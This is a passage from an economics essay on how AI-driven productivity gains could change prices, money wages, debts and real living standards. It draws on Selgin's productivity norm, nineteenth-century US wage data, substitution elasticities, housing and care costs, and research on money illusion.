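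The last two columns add up to $80,000 in every outcome after automation. The economy produces the same amount in each, and the debt only affects how the borrower and lender divide it. The lender's share is larger when money wages are lower.

A fixed debt becomes easier to repay when wages rise and harder when they fall. A $12,000 payment takes 600 hours of work at $20 an hour. It would take six hours at $2,000 an hour and 1,200 hours, more than half a working year, at $10. Savers face the opposite risk, because their money buys less when prices rise with wages. If a haircut also cost $2,000, their life savings might buy only a few.

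A borrower may also be unable to sell. If house prices halve along with everything else, someone who owes $200,000 on a $250,000 house now owes it on a house worth $125,000, and would need another $75,000 to clear the loan after a sale. In *The first victim of AI is the economy. Welcome to the 2030s*, the Irish economist and columnist David McWilliams (2026) asks how people will repay their debts if AI makes prices fall across the board. The table suggests that much of the answer depends on money wages. A worker whose pay holds at $50,000 can make the payment as easily as before, however far prices fall. A worker whose pay drops to $40,000 has to find the same $12,000 from a smaller income, even though everything else is cheaper.

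### Why monetary policy largely picks the outcome

Ovens determine how many loaves an hour of work makes, but whether a loaf costs $2 or 2 cents depends on how many dollars people spend.

Suppose the haircut economy has 100 people, half cutting hair and half baking, both before and after the new ovens. In one hour they used to produce 50 haircuts and 500 loaves, which sold for $2,000 altogether. Now they produce 50 haircuts and 50,000 loaves. Bread can stay at $2 a loaf and haircuts can rise to $2,000 only if total spending rises to $200,000 an hour. If spending stays at $2,000, the wage can stay at $20 and bread has to fall to 2 cents a loaf. If spending drops to $1,000, the wage and the price of a haircut have to fall to $10.

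Central banks influence total spending, mostly by raising or lowering interest rates, which makes borrowing more or less expensive. They don't control spending precisely, and their decisions take months to have their full effect. But over several years, a central bank strongly influences which row of the haircut table comes true.

Most central banks try to keep inflation low and steady. For the basket of five loaves and half a haircut, the price index would stay exactly level if the wage and the price of a haircut were both $39.60 and a loaf cost about 4 cents. Bread would be 98 percent cheaper, while haircut prices and wages would both almost double. So under an ordinary inflation target, a productivity gain arrives partly as cheaper machine-made goods and partly as higher money wages.

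### Selgin's case for letting prices fall

George Selgin, an American economist, thinks central banks should keep total spending steady instead of prices. Under his "productivity norm", the central bank adjusts spending only for the growth of the workforce or, in another version, of labour and capital together. Money wages then stay roughly flat, while prices fall as production becomes more efficient and rise if a war or a failed harvest makes it less efficient. American productivity grew by about 2 percent a year between 1948 and 1976, and Selgin calculates that consumer prices, which nearly tripled over that period, would have roughly halved under his rule.

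One of his arguments for letting prices fall is that fewer prices have to change. He imagines ten goods and three kinds of input, such as labour, each costing $8. One good then comes to need a quarter of the inputs it did before, and the other nine need half. If input prices stay at $8, one good falls to $2 and nine fall to $4, for a total of ten price changes. If the central bank instead keeps the price index level, inputs rise to $16.84, nine goods rise to $8.42 and one falls to $4.21, for a total of 13. An hour's pay buys 2.1 times as much either way. This argument probably matters less now that many shops can change their prices electronically, but the 13 changes include wages, which employers and workers still have to negotiate.

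Selgin's stronger argument concerns who has a reason to act. Bakeries whose costs have fallen by 99 percent can cut their prices without hurting their profits, and they expect to, because they often bought their ovens to undercut rivals. Keeping prices up requires the central bank to add money to the economy, which takes time to reach everyone's wages and may reach them unevenly. Selgin's example is the 1920s, when American prices were almost flat although productivity was rising fast. Profits at a sample of 99 industrial companies went from $416 million in 1924 to $1,065 million in 1929, while total wages rose only about 6 percent between 1923 and 1929. When prices are stable, workers gain only if employers raise their pay, and employers in those years were slow to do so. Selgin, like some economists of the time, blames the policy of keeping prices stable for feeding the stock market boom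 that ended in the crash of 1929. Many economists disagree and regard the stable prices of the 1920s as a sign of a healthy economy.

Selgin's argument about debts relies on a distinction the economist Samuel Bailey drew in 1837. If prices halve because people are spending less, a lender who gets back £100 gains at the borrower's expense. But if prices halve because everyone has become twice as productive, the borrower can earn the £100 as easily as before, and the lender shares in the general improvement. In the mortgage table, for example, the worker whose pay stays at $50,000 gains 60 percent, and so does the lender.

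That result depends on the borrower earning the average wage. Productivity can double across the economy while a particular borrower's trade disappears, and that borrower still owes the same mortgage. Inflation would have helped by shrinking the real value of the debt. John Maynard Keynes, who considered a rule like Selgin's and rejected it, saw a social advantage in letting the burden of old debts dwindle.

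### Pay that resists cuts

Employers rarely cut money wages, because workers resent it and managers worry that the best people will leave. This makes the $10 outcome in the haircut table the most dangerous of the three. If total spending falls to $1,000 an hour and nobody will accept less than $20 an hour, that pays for only 50 hours of work, and half the population has no job. Prices cannot fall to a cent a loaf either, because bakers still cost $20 an hour.

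Selgin's rule avoids this on average, because it keeps the average money wage from falling. But when the average stays flat and demand shifts between trades, some wages have to fall. Suppose productivity grows 2 percent a year and demand for one trade declines, so that its pay has to grow 3 percentage points less than the average. With 2 percent inflation, the average money wage rises about 4 percent and workers in the declining trade still get a 1 percent raise. Under Selgin's rule, they need a 3 percent cut. George Akerlof, William Dickens and George Perry argued in 1996 that economies need some inflation because, without it, employers who cannot cut pay cut jobs instead.

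Selgin replies that employers will often keep paying the old wage through a temporary slump, and that if the decline is permanent, layoffs push people towards industries that need them. He thinks inflation would only keep workers longer in trades that need fewer of them. He may be right about efficiency, but layoffs are hard on the people who lose their jobs. Automation makes this problem bigger, because it affects the labour market mainly by shifting demand from some kinds of work to others.

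The Money Illusion's *Some thoughts on Selgin’s productivity norm*, a post on an economics blog, suggests a softer version of the rule, in which a central bank could aim for money wages to grow 2 percent a year. Average inflation would then be about zero, and wages in a declining trade could fall somewhat behind the average without being cut. Prices would still fall faster when productivity grew faster, which matters most to Selgin.

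### Automation that raises prices first

The St. Louis Fed's *How Does Productivity Affect Inflation, Jobs and Pay?* (2026) explains that higher productivity from AI could help reduce inflation. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) argue in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a Pompeu Fabra University working paper, that AI could raise inflation at first.

In the haircut economy workers receive all the income, because labour is the only cost. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms produce with both workers and machines, and AI lets machines take over more of the tasks. That has two effects on pay:

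real wage = labour share × output per worker

Automation raises output per worker (the productivity effect) and reduces the labour share of income (the displacement effect). In one numerical example, the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent. If output per worker did not change, the real wage at which everyone could find work would fall by 5 percent, because 0.57 ÷ 0.60 = 0.95. Output per worker eventually rises by 10 percent, so the real wage ends up 4.5 percent higher than at the start, because 0.57 × 1.10 ÷ 0.60 = 1.045. But firms need years to build the machines, and the labour share falls sooner than output rises, so for a while full employment requires a lower real wage than before.

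If employers do not cut money wages, the real wage can fall only through higher prices. With pay stuck at $20 an hour, a 5 percent fall in the real wage would require prices to rise about 5.3 percent over the course of the change. The central bank must either let inflation rise and keep people in work, or hold inflation down and accept unemployment. In the model, inflation jumps at first, then drops slightly below target once the new machines are in place and productivity has caught up.

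Whether prices rise or fall at the start depends on which effect is larger. When the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, output per worker has to rise by more than 5.3 percent for prices to fall if money wages stay the same. An AI that does the work slightly more cheaply than people will not raise output that much, but one that does it ten times more cheaply might. Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of numbers "highly speculative", and the gain in their example is modest compared with what many AI researchers expect.

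The model also has a worse outcome, with neither higher pay nor cheaper goods. Workers spend all their income and the owners of machines save much of theirs, so total spending weakens when income shifts from workers to owners. If the central bank leaves inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged, output falls by about 7 percent and workers' total income by about 12 percent, even though machines could produce more than ever. Lower interest rates can prevent this, but they are hard to push below zero because people can hold cash instead. In one version of the model, rates reach zero after the investment boom ends. Fornaro and Wolf suggest paying employers a subsidy for each worker or cutting taxes on labour, which would make hiring cheaper without reducing anyone's pay.

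Selgin does not think falling prices would drive interest rates to zero. In *gentle nudge toward gentle deflation* (2009), part of an online debate at Cato Unbound, he argues that the real interest rate will almost never be lower than productivity growth, because people who expect to be richer in future have less reason to save now. If productivity grows 4 percent a year and prices fall at the same rate, a bond that earns 9 percent in goods still pays about 5 percent in money.

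The two sides disagree mostly about who gets the gains and how long they last. Selgin's reasoning fits an economy where productivity keeps growing and most people expect to benefit. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, automation raises output to a new level and then stops, and the gains go first to people who save much of their income. They acknowledge that if AI also sped up scientific discovery, expectations of faster growth could raise spending instead.

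### American wages and prices, 1870 to 1890

Prices in the United States fell during two decades of the late nineteenth century, and real wages rose in both. The economist Clarence Long compiled the figures for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The money wages come from *The Course of Money Wages during 1860-1890* (Long 1960), and the cost of living and real wages from *The Buying Power of Wages and Earnings* (Long 1960), a later chapter of the same book.

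| | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | Change, 1870–1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily money wage, manufacturing in the eastern states | $1.79 | $1.54 | $1.75 | down 2 percent |
| Cost of living (1860 = 100) | 141 | 110 | 98 | down 30 percent |
| Real daily wage (1860 = 100) | 107 | 118 | 150 | up 40 percent |

A factory worker's daily pay was about the same in 1890 as in 1870, but it bought 40 percent more. This resembles the haircut economy with the wage still at $20. The 1870s alone were closer to the case where the wage falls to $10. Pay dropped 14 percent, but prices dropped 22 percent, so the real wage rose 10 percent. In the 1880s, pay rose 14 percent while prices fell another 11 percent, so the real wage rose 27 percent.

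Employers cut money wages after 1873, so pay was less rigid than it is now. But prices fell faster than wages, and real wages dropped in only one year of that decade, by 5 percent in 1877. Debtors had a harder time, since a fixed payment of $100 took 56 days of factory work to earn in 1870, 65 days in 1880 and 57 in 1890.

Machines were only part of the reason prices fell. Prices had risen sharply during the Civil War, reaching 176 on Long's index in 1865, and much of the later fall reversed that rise. Productivity explains real wages better than it explains prices. *Summary and Conclusions* (Long 1960) compares real daily wages, from a broader set of wage reports, with real output per worker in manufacturing, mining, construction and farming. Output per worker rose 21 percent in the 1870s and 27 percent in the 1880s, while real wages rose 19 percent and 25 percent. Capital per factory worker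 roughly doubled between 1860 and 1890, and apparently all of that increase came in the 1880s, when real wages grew fastest. Unions had little effect on wages, since they typically included only 1 or 2 percent of the labour force. Long did not claim that productivity fully explained the rise in pay, because the data were too poor.

The estimate that real wages rose 40 percent comes from poor data. The wages come from 49 manufacturing firms whose records covered the whole period, so firms that failed are missing. An older price index, which Long rejected, shows the cost of living falling much less, from 156 in 1870 to 124 in 1890. With that index, the real wage rises about 23 percent.

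Long traces most of the gap in the earlier decades to a mistake in the older index, which averaged the percentage changes in local prices instead of the prices themselves. Suppose butter goes from 20 to 29 cents in Philadelphia and from 30 to 20 cents in a town in Indiana. The average price falls 2 percent, from 25 cents to 24.5. But the price rises 45 percent in Philadelphia and falls 33 percent in the Indiana town, and averaging those two changes gives a rise of 6 percent. Long's index looks like the better guide, but real wages rose by either one.

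Real wages kept rising for a few years after Long's figures end. Measured in 1914 dollars, hourly pay in manufacturing rose from 15.8 cents in 1890 to 17.2 cents in 1896, then slipped to 16.6 cents in 1898, according to *Real Wages* (Rees and Jacobs, 1961).

Prices also fell in Britain, by 22 percent between 1873 and 1896. Over the same period, average income per person went from £34.53 to £36.14 in money but rose 34 percent in what it could buy, according to the figures Selgin uses. People at the time called this period the Great Depression. Farming and some older industries were struggling, and falling prices made many people think the rest of the economy was too. Prices began to rise again in the late 1890s. The economist Arthur Pigou later pointed out that British real wages stopped growing at that time and that, apart from the effect of people moving into better-paid jobs, they fell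 between then and the First World War.

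## How much a cheap good adds to a real wage

Machines rarely make everything cheaper at once. A worker's clothes and software may become nearly free while rent, child care and dental care cost as much as before. The gain in the worker's real wage depends on the share of the budget that gets cheaper and on how willing the worker is to buy more of the cheap things in place of expensive ones.

### Four workers and one price cut

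Suppose four workers each earn $50,000 and spend half of it on machine-made goods and half on everything else. The price of machine-made goods then falls by 99 percent, while pay and all other prices stay the same. The workers differ only in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily they switch between the two kinds of goods when relative prices change. It is 0 for a worker who always buys them in the same proportions and 2 for one who switches readily.

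Economists often work out the price index for such a worker with this formula, in which ^ means "to the power of":

price index = (s × p^(1 − e) + (1 − s) × q^(1 − e)) ^ (1 ÷ (1 − e))

Here s is the share of the old budget spent on machine-made goods, and e is the elasticity. The new price of machine-made goods, as a fraction of the old one, is p, and q is the same fraction for everything else. If e is exactly 1, the last step would divide by zero, so economists use the value the formula approaches as e nears 1, which is p^s × q^(1 − s).

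In the example, s is 0.5, p is 0.01 and q is 1. For the worker with an elasticity of 0.5, 0.01^0.5 is 0.1, so the bracket is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Squaring it gives an index of 0.3025. Pay has not changed, so the real wage is 1 ÷ 0.3025, or 3.3 times its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Price index | Real wage | Machine-made goods bought | Other things bought | Machine-made share of spending |
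|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed basket) | 0.505 | 1.98 times | 1.98 times as much | 1.98 times as much | 1 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.3025 | 3.3 times | 18 times | 1.8 times | 9 percent |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 times | 100 times | the same | 50 percent |
| 2 | 0.0198 | 50.5 times | 198 times | 0.02 times | 99 percent |

The fixed-basket worker can buy 1.98 times as much of everything. The other three could do the same, so they gain at least that much.

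The higher figures depend on workers' tastes. The worker with an elasticity of 1 has 100 times as many machine-made goods and the same amount of housing and care as before. This worker's real wage is 10 times higher in the sense that they would be equally content with $500,000 at the old prices, which would buy ten times as much of both kinds of goods. The worker with an elasticity of 2 gains fiftyfold only by happily giving up 98 percent of what machines do not make. Few people seem likely to do that with housing and medical care.

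Elasticity estimates for broad kinds of spending tend to be below 1. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.67 for switching between public services and private consumption, the middle of a range of 0.60 to 0.74 from 17 European countries. At 0.67, the worker's gain would be about 4.5 times. But the European estimates come from ordinary price changes over several decades, and nobody knows whether people would behave the same way after a hundredfold change.

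Price statistics pick up some of this switching. The United States publishes a "chained" price index that accounts for people switching between categories of spending as relative prices change. From 2013 to 2025 it rose about 0.3 percentage points a year less, on average, than the ordinary index, according to figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The difference is modest, but relative prices also changed only modestly over that period.

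### The part of the budget that stays dear

If machine-made goods became completely free, the fixed-basket worker would still need $25,000 for everything else, and $50,000 buys that twice. In general, when a share s of the budget gets cheaper and the basket is fixed, the real wage can never rise to more than

1 ÷ (1 − s)

times its old level. The limit is 2 if half the budget gets cheaper, 10 if it is 90 percent and 100 if it is 99 percent. For the worker with an elasticity of 0.5 the limit in the example is 4. With an elasticity of 1 or more there is no limit, because the worker can always move further towards the cheap goods.

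"Everything else is 99 percent cheaper" is therefore a far stronger claim than "everything machines make is 99 percent cheaper". If everything else is 99 percent cheaper, a fixed money wage buys 100 times as much. If only machine-made goods are, it buys 9.2 times as much when those goods make up 90 percent of a fixed basket, and 1.98 times as much when they make up half.

Physical goods, from food and petrol to cars, make up 36.7 percent of the basket behind the US consumer price index. If all of them became 99 percent cheaper, the same pay would buy 1.57 times the old basket. If everything except shelter became 99 percent cheaper, including doctors, schools and haircuts, it would buy 2.8 times as much as before. The gain would be a hundredfold if shelter, which is 35.2 percent of the basket, became 99 percent cheaper too.

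The expensive half of the basket can also rise in price. If its price doubles while the price of machine-made goods falls by 99 percent, the fixed basket costs 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.005 times what it did, so a worker who keeps buying it is very slightly worse off. Workers who substitute toward the cheaper goods keep some or nearly all of their gain. Their real wage is 1.7 times its old level with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 7 times with 1 and 50 times with 2.

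At the pace in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, the price of the other half would double in about 17 years. Money wages would normally rise over that time too, but a worker whose pay stayed at $50,000 would have lost the whole gain.

### Why spending moves to what machines do not make

When machine-made goods become 100 times cheaper compared with other things, a worker with an elasticity of 0.5 buys 10 times as many of them for each unit of everything else, because 100^0.5 is 10. Ten times the quantity at a hundredth of the price is a tenth of the spending. A budget that was split one to one is now split one to ten, so the cheap half has shrunk to 9 percent. (In the bread example, haircuts with the same elasticity took 99 percent of spending, because barbers could not supply more of them. Here the worker can buy more care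 at the old price.)

Computing looks like a real example of a very cheap good that takes up a small share of spending. According to Jones's essay for AI Frontiers, a smartphone can do about 500 billion multiplications a minute, and running it for that minute costs about a five-thousandth of a person's wage. Yet American business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of national output. In the consumer price index, computers and their accessories make up 0.32 percent of household spending, about half as much as haircuts and other personal care services. Meals out make up 5.3 percent.

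Those figures leave out a lot of computing that is counted in other spending categories. Adding software, phones, and mobile and internet service brings the household figure to about 3 percent, and the price of a car or a bank account includes some computing too. But the total is small for something people use all day.

Farming declined over a longer period, from 21.5 percent of American workers and 7.7 percent of national output in 1930 to 1.9 percent and 0.7 percent in 2000. Cheaper food explains only part of this, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, whatever it costs. The economists Benjamin Dennis and Talan İşcan found that this income effect explained almost all of the movement of workers out of American farming before the 1950s, and that faster productivity growth on farms was the main cause afterwards. The formula above ignores the income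 effect because it assumes that someone with twice the pay buys twice as much of everything.

### Housing and land

American prices have moved far apart since the early 1980s, and the main categories that stayed dear are large ones.

| Category | Share of spending, September 2026 | Price index, October 2026 (1982–84 = 100) | Compared with prices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 percent | 337.5 | 1 |
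| Durable goods, such as cars and furniture | 10.5 percent | 124.0 | 0.37 |
| Clothing and shoes | 2.5 percent | 138.4 | 0.41 |
| Food at home | 8.2 percent | 322.9 | 0.96 |
| Shelter | 35.2 percent | 432.7 | 1.28 |
| Medical care services | 6.8 percent | 657.1 | 1.95 |

Shelter prices are still rising faster than prices overall. In the year to February 2026, they rose 3.0 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for all prices, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau could not publish most yearly changes for October 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025.

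The index does not describe every household's housing costs. Nearly three quarters of the shelter category is an estimate of the rent that home owners would pay for their own homes. An owner with a fixed-rate mortgage does not pay more when that estimate rises, but a tenant pays more when the landlord raises the rent.

Machines could make houses cheaper to build, but they cannot make more land where people want to live. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) examines whether land gets more expensive as other things get cheaper. In Song's model, people buy a machine-made good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a third good that stands for everything else. The total rent on land rises if and only if people spend less in total on the machine-made good.

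Suppose a town's residents have $100 million a year besides what they earn from renting out land, and always spend as much on land as on the third good. If they spend $40 million on machine-made goods, $60 million is left for the third good, so land rents are also $60 million. If machine-made goods then get so cheap that people can buy all they want for $10 million, spending on the third good and land rents each rise to $90 million, for the same land. If people instead find so many uses for the cheap goods that they spend $60 million on them, rents fall to $40 million.

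So the same condition that shifts spending away from machine-made goods also raises the price of land, and the worker with an elasticity of 0.5 cannot assume that rent will stay the same. The extra rent goes to landowners, including workers who own their homes. In the town above, someone who has average income from other sources but owns no land ends up renting half the average amount of land, however cheap machine-made goods become.

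Song's model has one good in fixed supply and no construction, so it fits land in a crowded city better than housing across a whole country. Where planners allow taller buildings, each home needs less land, and a cheaper way of building would lower rents directly.

### Care

Medical care services cost 6.6 times as much in October 2026 as in the early 1980s, while durable goods cost 1.24 times as much. If both prices followed their category's average, a treatment that cost the same as a washing machine in the early 1980s would now cost as much as more than five washing machines.

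Jones thinks AI will make diagnosis and paperwork much cheaper. But nurses still have to put in drips, change beds and move patients, and a cheaper diagnosis does not reduce the number of people who need treatment. Diagnosis is only part of the cost of care, just as corn is only part of the cost of corn chips, so making it cheaper has a limited effect on the total. Robots that could do the physical work would change this, though Jones thinks they are far off.

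The price of care tends to rise with average pay because of the Baumol effect. As with haircuts, people whose own pay lags behind lose out. If childminders' pay doubles from $20 to $40 an hour and a parent still earns $20, the parent has to work two hours to pay for one hour of child care. Baumol noted that the rising cost of such services hurts the poor most.

National averages understate how much this matters to some families. Day care and preschool are only 0.69 percent of American consumer spending because most households have no small children. The index also understates medical care, because it counts what households pay but not what employers and governments pay for them.

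### Public services

Workers pay for state schools and hospitals mostly through taxes. If these services become more expensive, workers face higher taxes, worse services or more public debt, none of which shows up in a consumer price index.

Bastani and colleagues modelled this for the European Union in a November 2026 paper. Employees' pay makes up 78 percent of the value added in public services and 46 percent in the rest of the economy, so a general rise in wages raises costs more in public services. In the paper's main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each of those tasks initially becomes 20 percent cheaper. The economy grows by 12 percent, wages rise 2.8 percent relative to the price of private goods, and the cost of providing a given public service rises 1.5 percent.

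Public services would get more expensive relative to private goods even if they were automated just as quickly. If machines took over an extra 5 percent of tasks in both sectors, the model's equations would give a rise of about 0.9 percent in this relative price, because public services would still use more labour than the rest of the economy. But the price rises less than wages do, so public services take slightly fewer hours of work to pay for. In the main scenario, the tax on an hour's work could pay for just over 1 percent more public service than before.

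The effect on the government's budget is small too. If public services grow in line with what people want, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of the economy's output, but more expensive services account for only about a tenth of that. Most of the increase comes from income moving from wages to capital, which European governments tax less. If governments instead keep providing the same services, the deficit shrinks by about 1.5 percent of output. Public services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit, compared with the 11.3 percent that people would want.

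These effects come from a moderate amount of automation, and they depend on the assumption that firms can get all the capital they want at an unchanged price. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages in the model fall.

Some services are expensive for reasons other than rising wages elsewhere. American universities had about 16 students per teacher in both 1981 and 2011, while tuition rose a great deal, which fits the Baumol effect. Robert Archibald and David Feldman concluded in 2006 that the effect was the main cause. Robert Martin and Carter Hill attributed 23 to 32 percent of the rise in costs to it, and Gary Rhoades and Joanna Frye rejected the explanation altogether, because academic pay had fallen as a share of costs while tuition rose. Other explanations include cuts in public subsidies and growth in administration. If those matter most, cheaper goods elsewhere did not cause the rise,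 and better management or more subsidy could reverse some of it.

### Poorer and richer households

The limit of 1 ÷ (1 − s) varies by household. Suppose one household spends half its budget on shelter and another spends a quarter, and everything except shelter becomes 99 percent cheaper. With fixed baskets, the first household's pay buys 1.98 times as much and the second's buys 3.9 times as much. Poorer households usually spend a larger share on rent, so they would tend to gain less from the same price changes.

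Ordinary price changes also affect households unequally. Petrol in the United States cost 37.4 percent more in October 2026 than a year before. That raises the cost of living by about 3 percent for a household that spends 8 percent of its budget on petrol, and by about 0.75 percent for one that spends 2 percent.

Over long periods the measured gaps are smaller than this suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a separate index for households that get more than half their income from clerical or wage-earning jobs, about 30 percent of the population. In October 2026 it stood at 331.1, compared with 337.5 for all urban households, a gap of about 2 percent after four decades. But because the index groups households by job, it leaves out many of the poorest, such as those with no one in work. The two indexes also use the same price data and differ only in how much each category of spending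 counts.

The wage-earner index would therefore miss differences in inflation between cheap and expensive products in the same category. If the food and clothes that low-paid workers buy rose in price half a percentage point a year faster than those that richer households buy, the gap would be about 5 percent after ten years, and an average index would overstate low-paid workers' real wage gains.

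### A limit on the gain, or a sign of it

Economists draw opposite conclusions from household budgets that go mostly to rent and care, and some see a limit on what automation can do. A review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which sectors that are hard to improve hold back growth even if AI takes over the generation of ideas. It also cites a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which growth is slower when tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1), because the economy still depends on human work that improves slowly.

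Others see the large share of spending that goes to slow-improving services as evidence of past success. Benjamin Jones writes that "the economy is largely a story of what we do badly", because whatever people learned to do well became too cheap to take up much of the budget. Baumol argued that a richer society can always afford its slow-improving services. For example, a country with an income of $100 billion that spends $20 billion on health care has $80 billion left for everything else. If its real income doubles and health spending rises sixfold to $120 billion, it still has $80 billion left.

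The second reading works for haircuts and nursing, where the price rose because pay did. It works badly for land, because a tenant who pays more rent for the same flat gains nothing from the increase. Measuring prices in hours of work helps to tell these cases apart. For example, the hours of work needed to pay for college tuition doubled, so workers lost from that increase.

For the worker with an elasticity of 0.5, the first 99 percent fall in the price of machine-made goods raised the real wage to 3.3 times its original level. It also cut those goods from half of the worker's spending to 9 percent, so a second 99 percent fall would raise the real wage by only another 19 percent. Halving the price of everything else instead would raise it by 86 percent. At that point, a modest saving on housing or care is worth more to this worker than another 99 percent fall in the price of machine-made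 goods.

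## Gains that pay packets and statistics do not show

When prices fall and pay does not change, a worker's payslip looks the same, so the worker may not notice the gain. Government statisticians can also miss part of a price fall, especially when products improve or new ones appear. Free services, such as the basic versions of AI chatbots, barely enter the statistics. Economists disagree about how much these hidden gains are worth.

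### Why people watch the money wage

Money illusion is the tendency to judge pay and prices by the number of dollars instead of by what the dollars buy. Shafir, Diamond and Tversky studied it in *Money Illusion* (1997) by presenting made-up stories to people at an airport and shopping malls in New Jersey and to students at Princeton. In one story, two women leave the same college a year apart and both start work on $30,000. Ann gets a 2 percent raise in her second year, when there is no inflation. Barbara gets a 5 percent raise in hers, when inflation is 4 percent. Barbara then earns $900 more than Ann, but her real wage has risen only about 1 percent (1.05 ÷ 1.04), half as much as Ann's.

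In one group of respondents, 71 percent said Ann was doing better in economic terms. In a second group, 64 percent said Barbara was happier, and in a third, 65 percent thought Ann was more likely to leave for another job. Most people could allow for inflation when the question prompted them to, but they still expected the bigger raise to feel better.

Another of the stories is closer to an economy in which automation lowers prices. Adam, Ben and Carl each inherit $200,000, buy a house with it and sell the house a year later. While Adam owns his house, all prices fall by about 25 percent, and he sells for $154,000. Prices do not change while Ben owns his, and he sells for $198,000. Prices rise by 25 percent while Carl owns his, and he sells for $246,000. Adam does best, because his $154,000 buys as much as $205,000 did a year earlier. Carl does worst, because his $246,000 buys only what $197,000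 did. Yet 48 percent of respondents ranked Carl first and 53 percent ranked Adam last.

People judge the fairness of pay in a similar way. In surveys that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1986, 62 percent thought it unfair for a company to cut pay by 7 percent when there was no inflation. Only 22 percent objected to a 5 percent raise when inflation was 12 percent, although that raise cuts the real wage by about 6 percent. Studying economics may not do much to correct this mistake. Cipriani, Lubian and Zago (2008), in *Money Illusion*, compared economics students in different years of their degrees and found no evidence that they learned to avoid it.

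These questions were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. But Stantcheva (2024), in *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?*, found something similar when she asked Americans about their own pay. She surveyed 1,500 people with multiple-choice questions and another 504 with open ones in December 2023 and January 2024. In the multiple-choice survey, 48 percent of respondents had received a raise. Among all respondents, 20 percent had a raise they credited mainly to their own performance, and only 9 percent had one they credited mainly to inflation. The rest of those with raises credited a mix of the two. A third said they would be less satisfied with their job if their pay and prices rose by the same amount.

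Someone who sees a raise as a personal achievement would probably see a pay cut as a personal setback, even if prices had fallen by more than their pay. Stantcheva did not ask about falling prices, however.

In the same survey, 81 percent said that prices rise faster than wages. The median respondent thought prices had gone up 5 percent in the past year, when the official figure was 3.4 percent. Someone whose pay rose 4 percent would therefore have gained 0.6 percent in real terms but, going by the median estimate, would think they had lost 1 percent. Most respondents could do the arithmetic, since 82 percent correctly calculated an inflation rate from two prices. They seem to have relied on what they saw in shops. When asked what most shaped their view of future inflation, 65 percent named price changes in their own recent purchases and 20 percent named official statistics. Shoppers see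 the price of food every week but the price of a television only once in several years, so a fall in television prices is easy to miss.

But the respondents had a point. The earnings figures Stantcheva cites show that the typical full-time worker's weekly pay, after inflation, rose 2.2 percent in 2023, but it had fallen 3.7 percent in 2021 and was still about 1 percent below its level at the end of 2020. That level was unusually high, partly because many low-paid workers had lost their jobs in the pandemic and dropped out of the figures. In the 1990s, Shiller (1997) found in *Why Do People Dislike Inflation?* that 77 percent of respondents said inflation had reduced their purchasing power, similar to the nearly three quarters who said so in Stantcheva's survey.

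### Better products and new ones

To build a price index, statisticians compare an item's price with its price in the same shop a month earlier. This works well for a bag of sugar but is harder for products that keep changing. If a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with a faster one at the same price, statisticians can treat the switch in several ways.

| How statisticians treat the new laptop | Price change they record |
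|---|---|
| As the same product | None |
| As a better product, with the extra speed worth $200 | A fall of 20 percent |
| As a different product, linked into the index | The average change for other laptops that month |

To value a new laptop's extra speed, statisticians can collect the prices of many laptops and estimate how much more buyers pay for each feature, such as speed, memory or screen size. Economists call this a hedonic adjustment. If the new laptop costs $1,000 and buyers pay $200 for the extra speed, it counts as an old one at $800.

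Linking can leave a large price fall out of a price index entirely. Suppose a household spends $10 a month on candles, then switches to a gas lamp that gives the same light for $2. Candles still cost $10, and the next year gas goes up to $2.10. If statisticians track candles until the switch and gas afterwards, they record no change for candles and then a 5 percent rise for gas. The index for lighting goes up 5 percent, although the household's cost of light has fallen 79 percent.

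New products are also hard to account for, because they have no earlier price. Statisticians usually wait until a product is common before tracking its price. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983 but entered the consumer price index only in 1998, so the index left out years of steep price falls. It leaves out the benefit of having the product at all, too. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, wrote that successive inventions in transport had "immeasurably increased" the value of an hour of human life. The index does not count the time saved by a shorter journey to work, because that saving does not lower the price of any item it tracks.

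### The price of light

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, used light to study how large these errors could become over a long period. He chose it because people have always wanted light and because a lumen, the unit of light output, means the same thing for a campfire and a fluorescent tube. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so it takes about 77 hours to produce a thousand lumen-hours, which an ordinary 60-watt bulb produces in about 70 minutes.

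William Nordhaus worked out how much light each device gave for its fuel, looked up what the fuel cost, and divided by the hourly wage. Nobody had good figures for the oldest devices, so he measured them himself. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes his tests with wood fires and a Roman oil lamp. He told the radio reporters Goldstein and Kestenbaum that he had lit an oil lamp in his dining room and written down the readings from a light meter.

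| Light source | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Wood fire, Stone Age | 58 hours |
| Sesame-oil lamp, Babylon, about 1750 BCE | 41.5 hours |
| Candle, 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| Ordinary light bulb, 1990 | about 2 seconds |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | about 0.4 seconds |

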